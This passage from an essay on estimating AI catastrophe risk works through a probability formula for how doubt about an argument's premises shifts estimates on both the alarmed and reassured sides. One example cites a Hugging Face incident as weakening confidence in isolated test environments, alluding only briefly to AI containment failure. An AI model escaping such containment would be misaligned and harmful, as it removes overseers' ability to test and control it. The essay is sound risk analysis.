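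The same test applies to people who say that AI is a normal technology. If they would describe every accident as the kind that all technologies have, and every sudden advance as one that will take decades to matter, no evidence could count against their view either. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about slow adoption is better because evidence could disprove it. The claim would be wrong if hospitals, banks and power companies handed important decisions to AI agents within a year or two of the agents' release, without long trials in less important roles.

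### Applying the failure formula to both sides

Doubt about an argument's assumptions should reduce confidence in it, whichever side it supports. Suppose one reader knows only an argument for danger, which gives catastrophe a 95 percent chance. Another knows only an argument for reassurance, which gives the same catastrophe a 5 percent chance. Each thinks their argument is 60 percent likely to be sound, and each would put the chance at 50 percent if it isn't. By the formula for argument failure, their overall estimates are

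Danger: 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.77

Reassurance: 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.23

Both readers move 18 percentage points towards the middle. They move equally only because the fallback estimate is 50 percent, and not knowing whether something will happen doesn't make its chance 50 percent. If both would otherwise have said 10 percent, their estimates would be 61 and 7 percent, so doubt would mostly count against the argument for danger. With a fallback of 90 percent, they would be 93 and 39 percent, and doubt would mostly count against the reassurance. (A single reader could not give both arguments a 60 percent chance, because they can't both be sound.)

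Evidence against a particular premise favours one side. Suppose the reassuring argument relied on isolated test environments, and the Hugging Face incident lowers its chance of being sound from 60 to 40 percent. If the reader who relies on that argument would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent were it unsound, their overall estimate rises from 23 to 32 percent. Now suppose developers found that safety methods which work on weak models also work on much stronger ones. If this lowered the chance that the worried reader's argument is sound by the same amount, that reader's estimate would fall from 77 to 68 percent.
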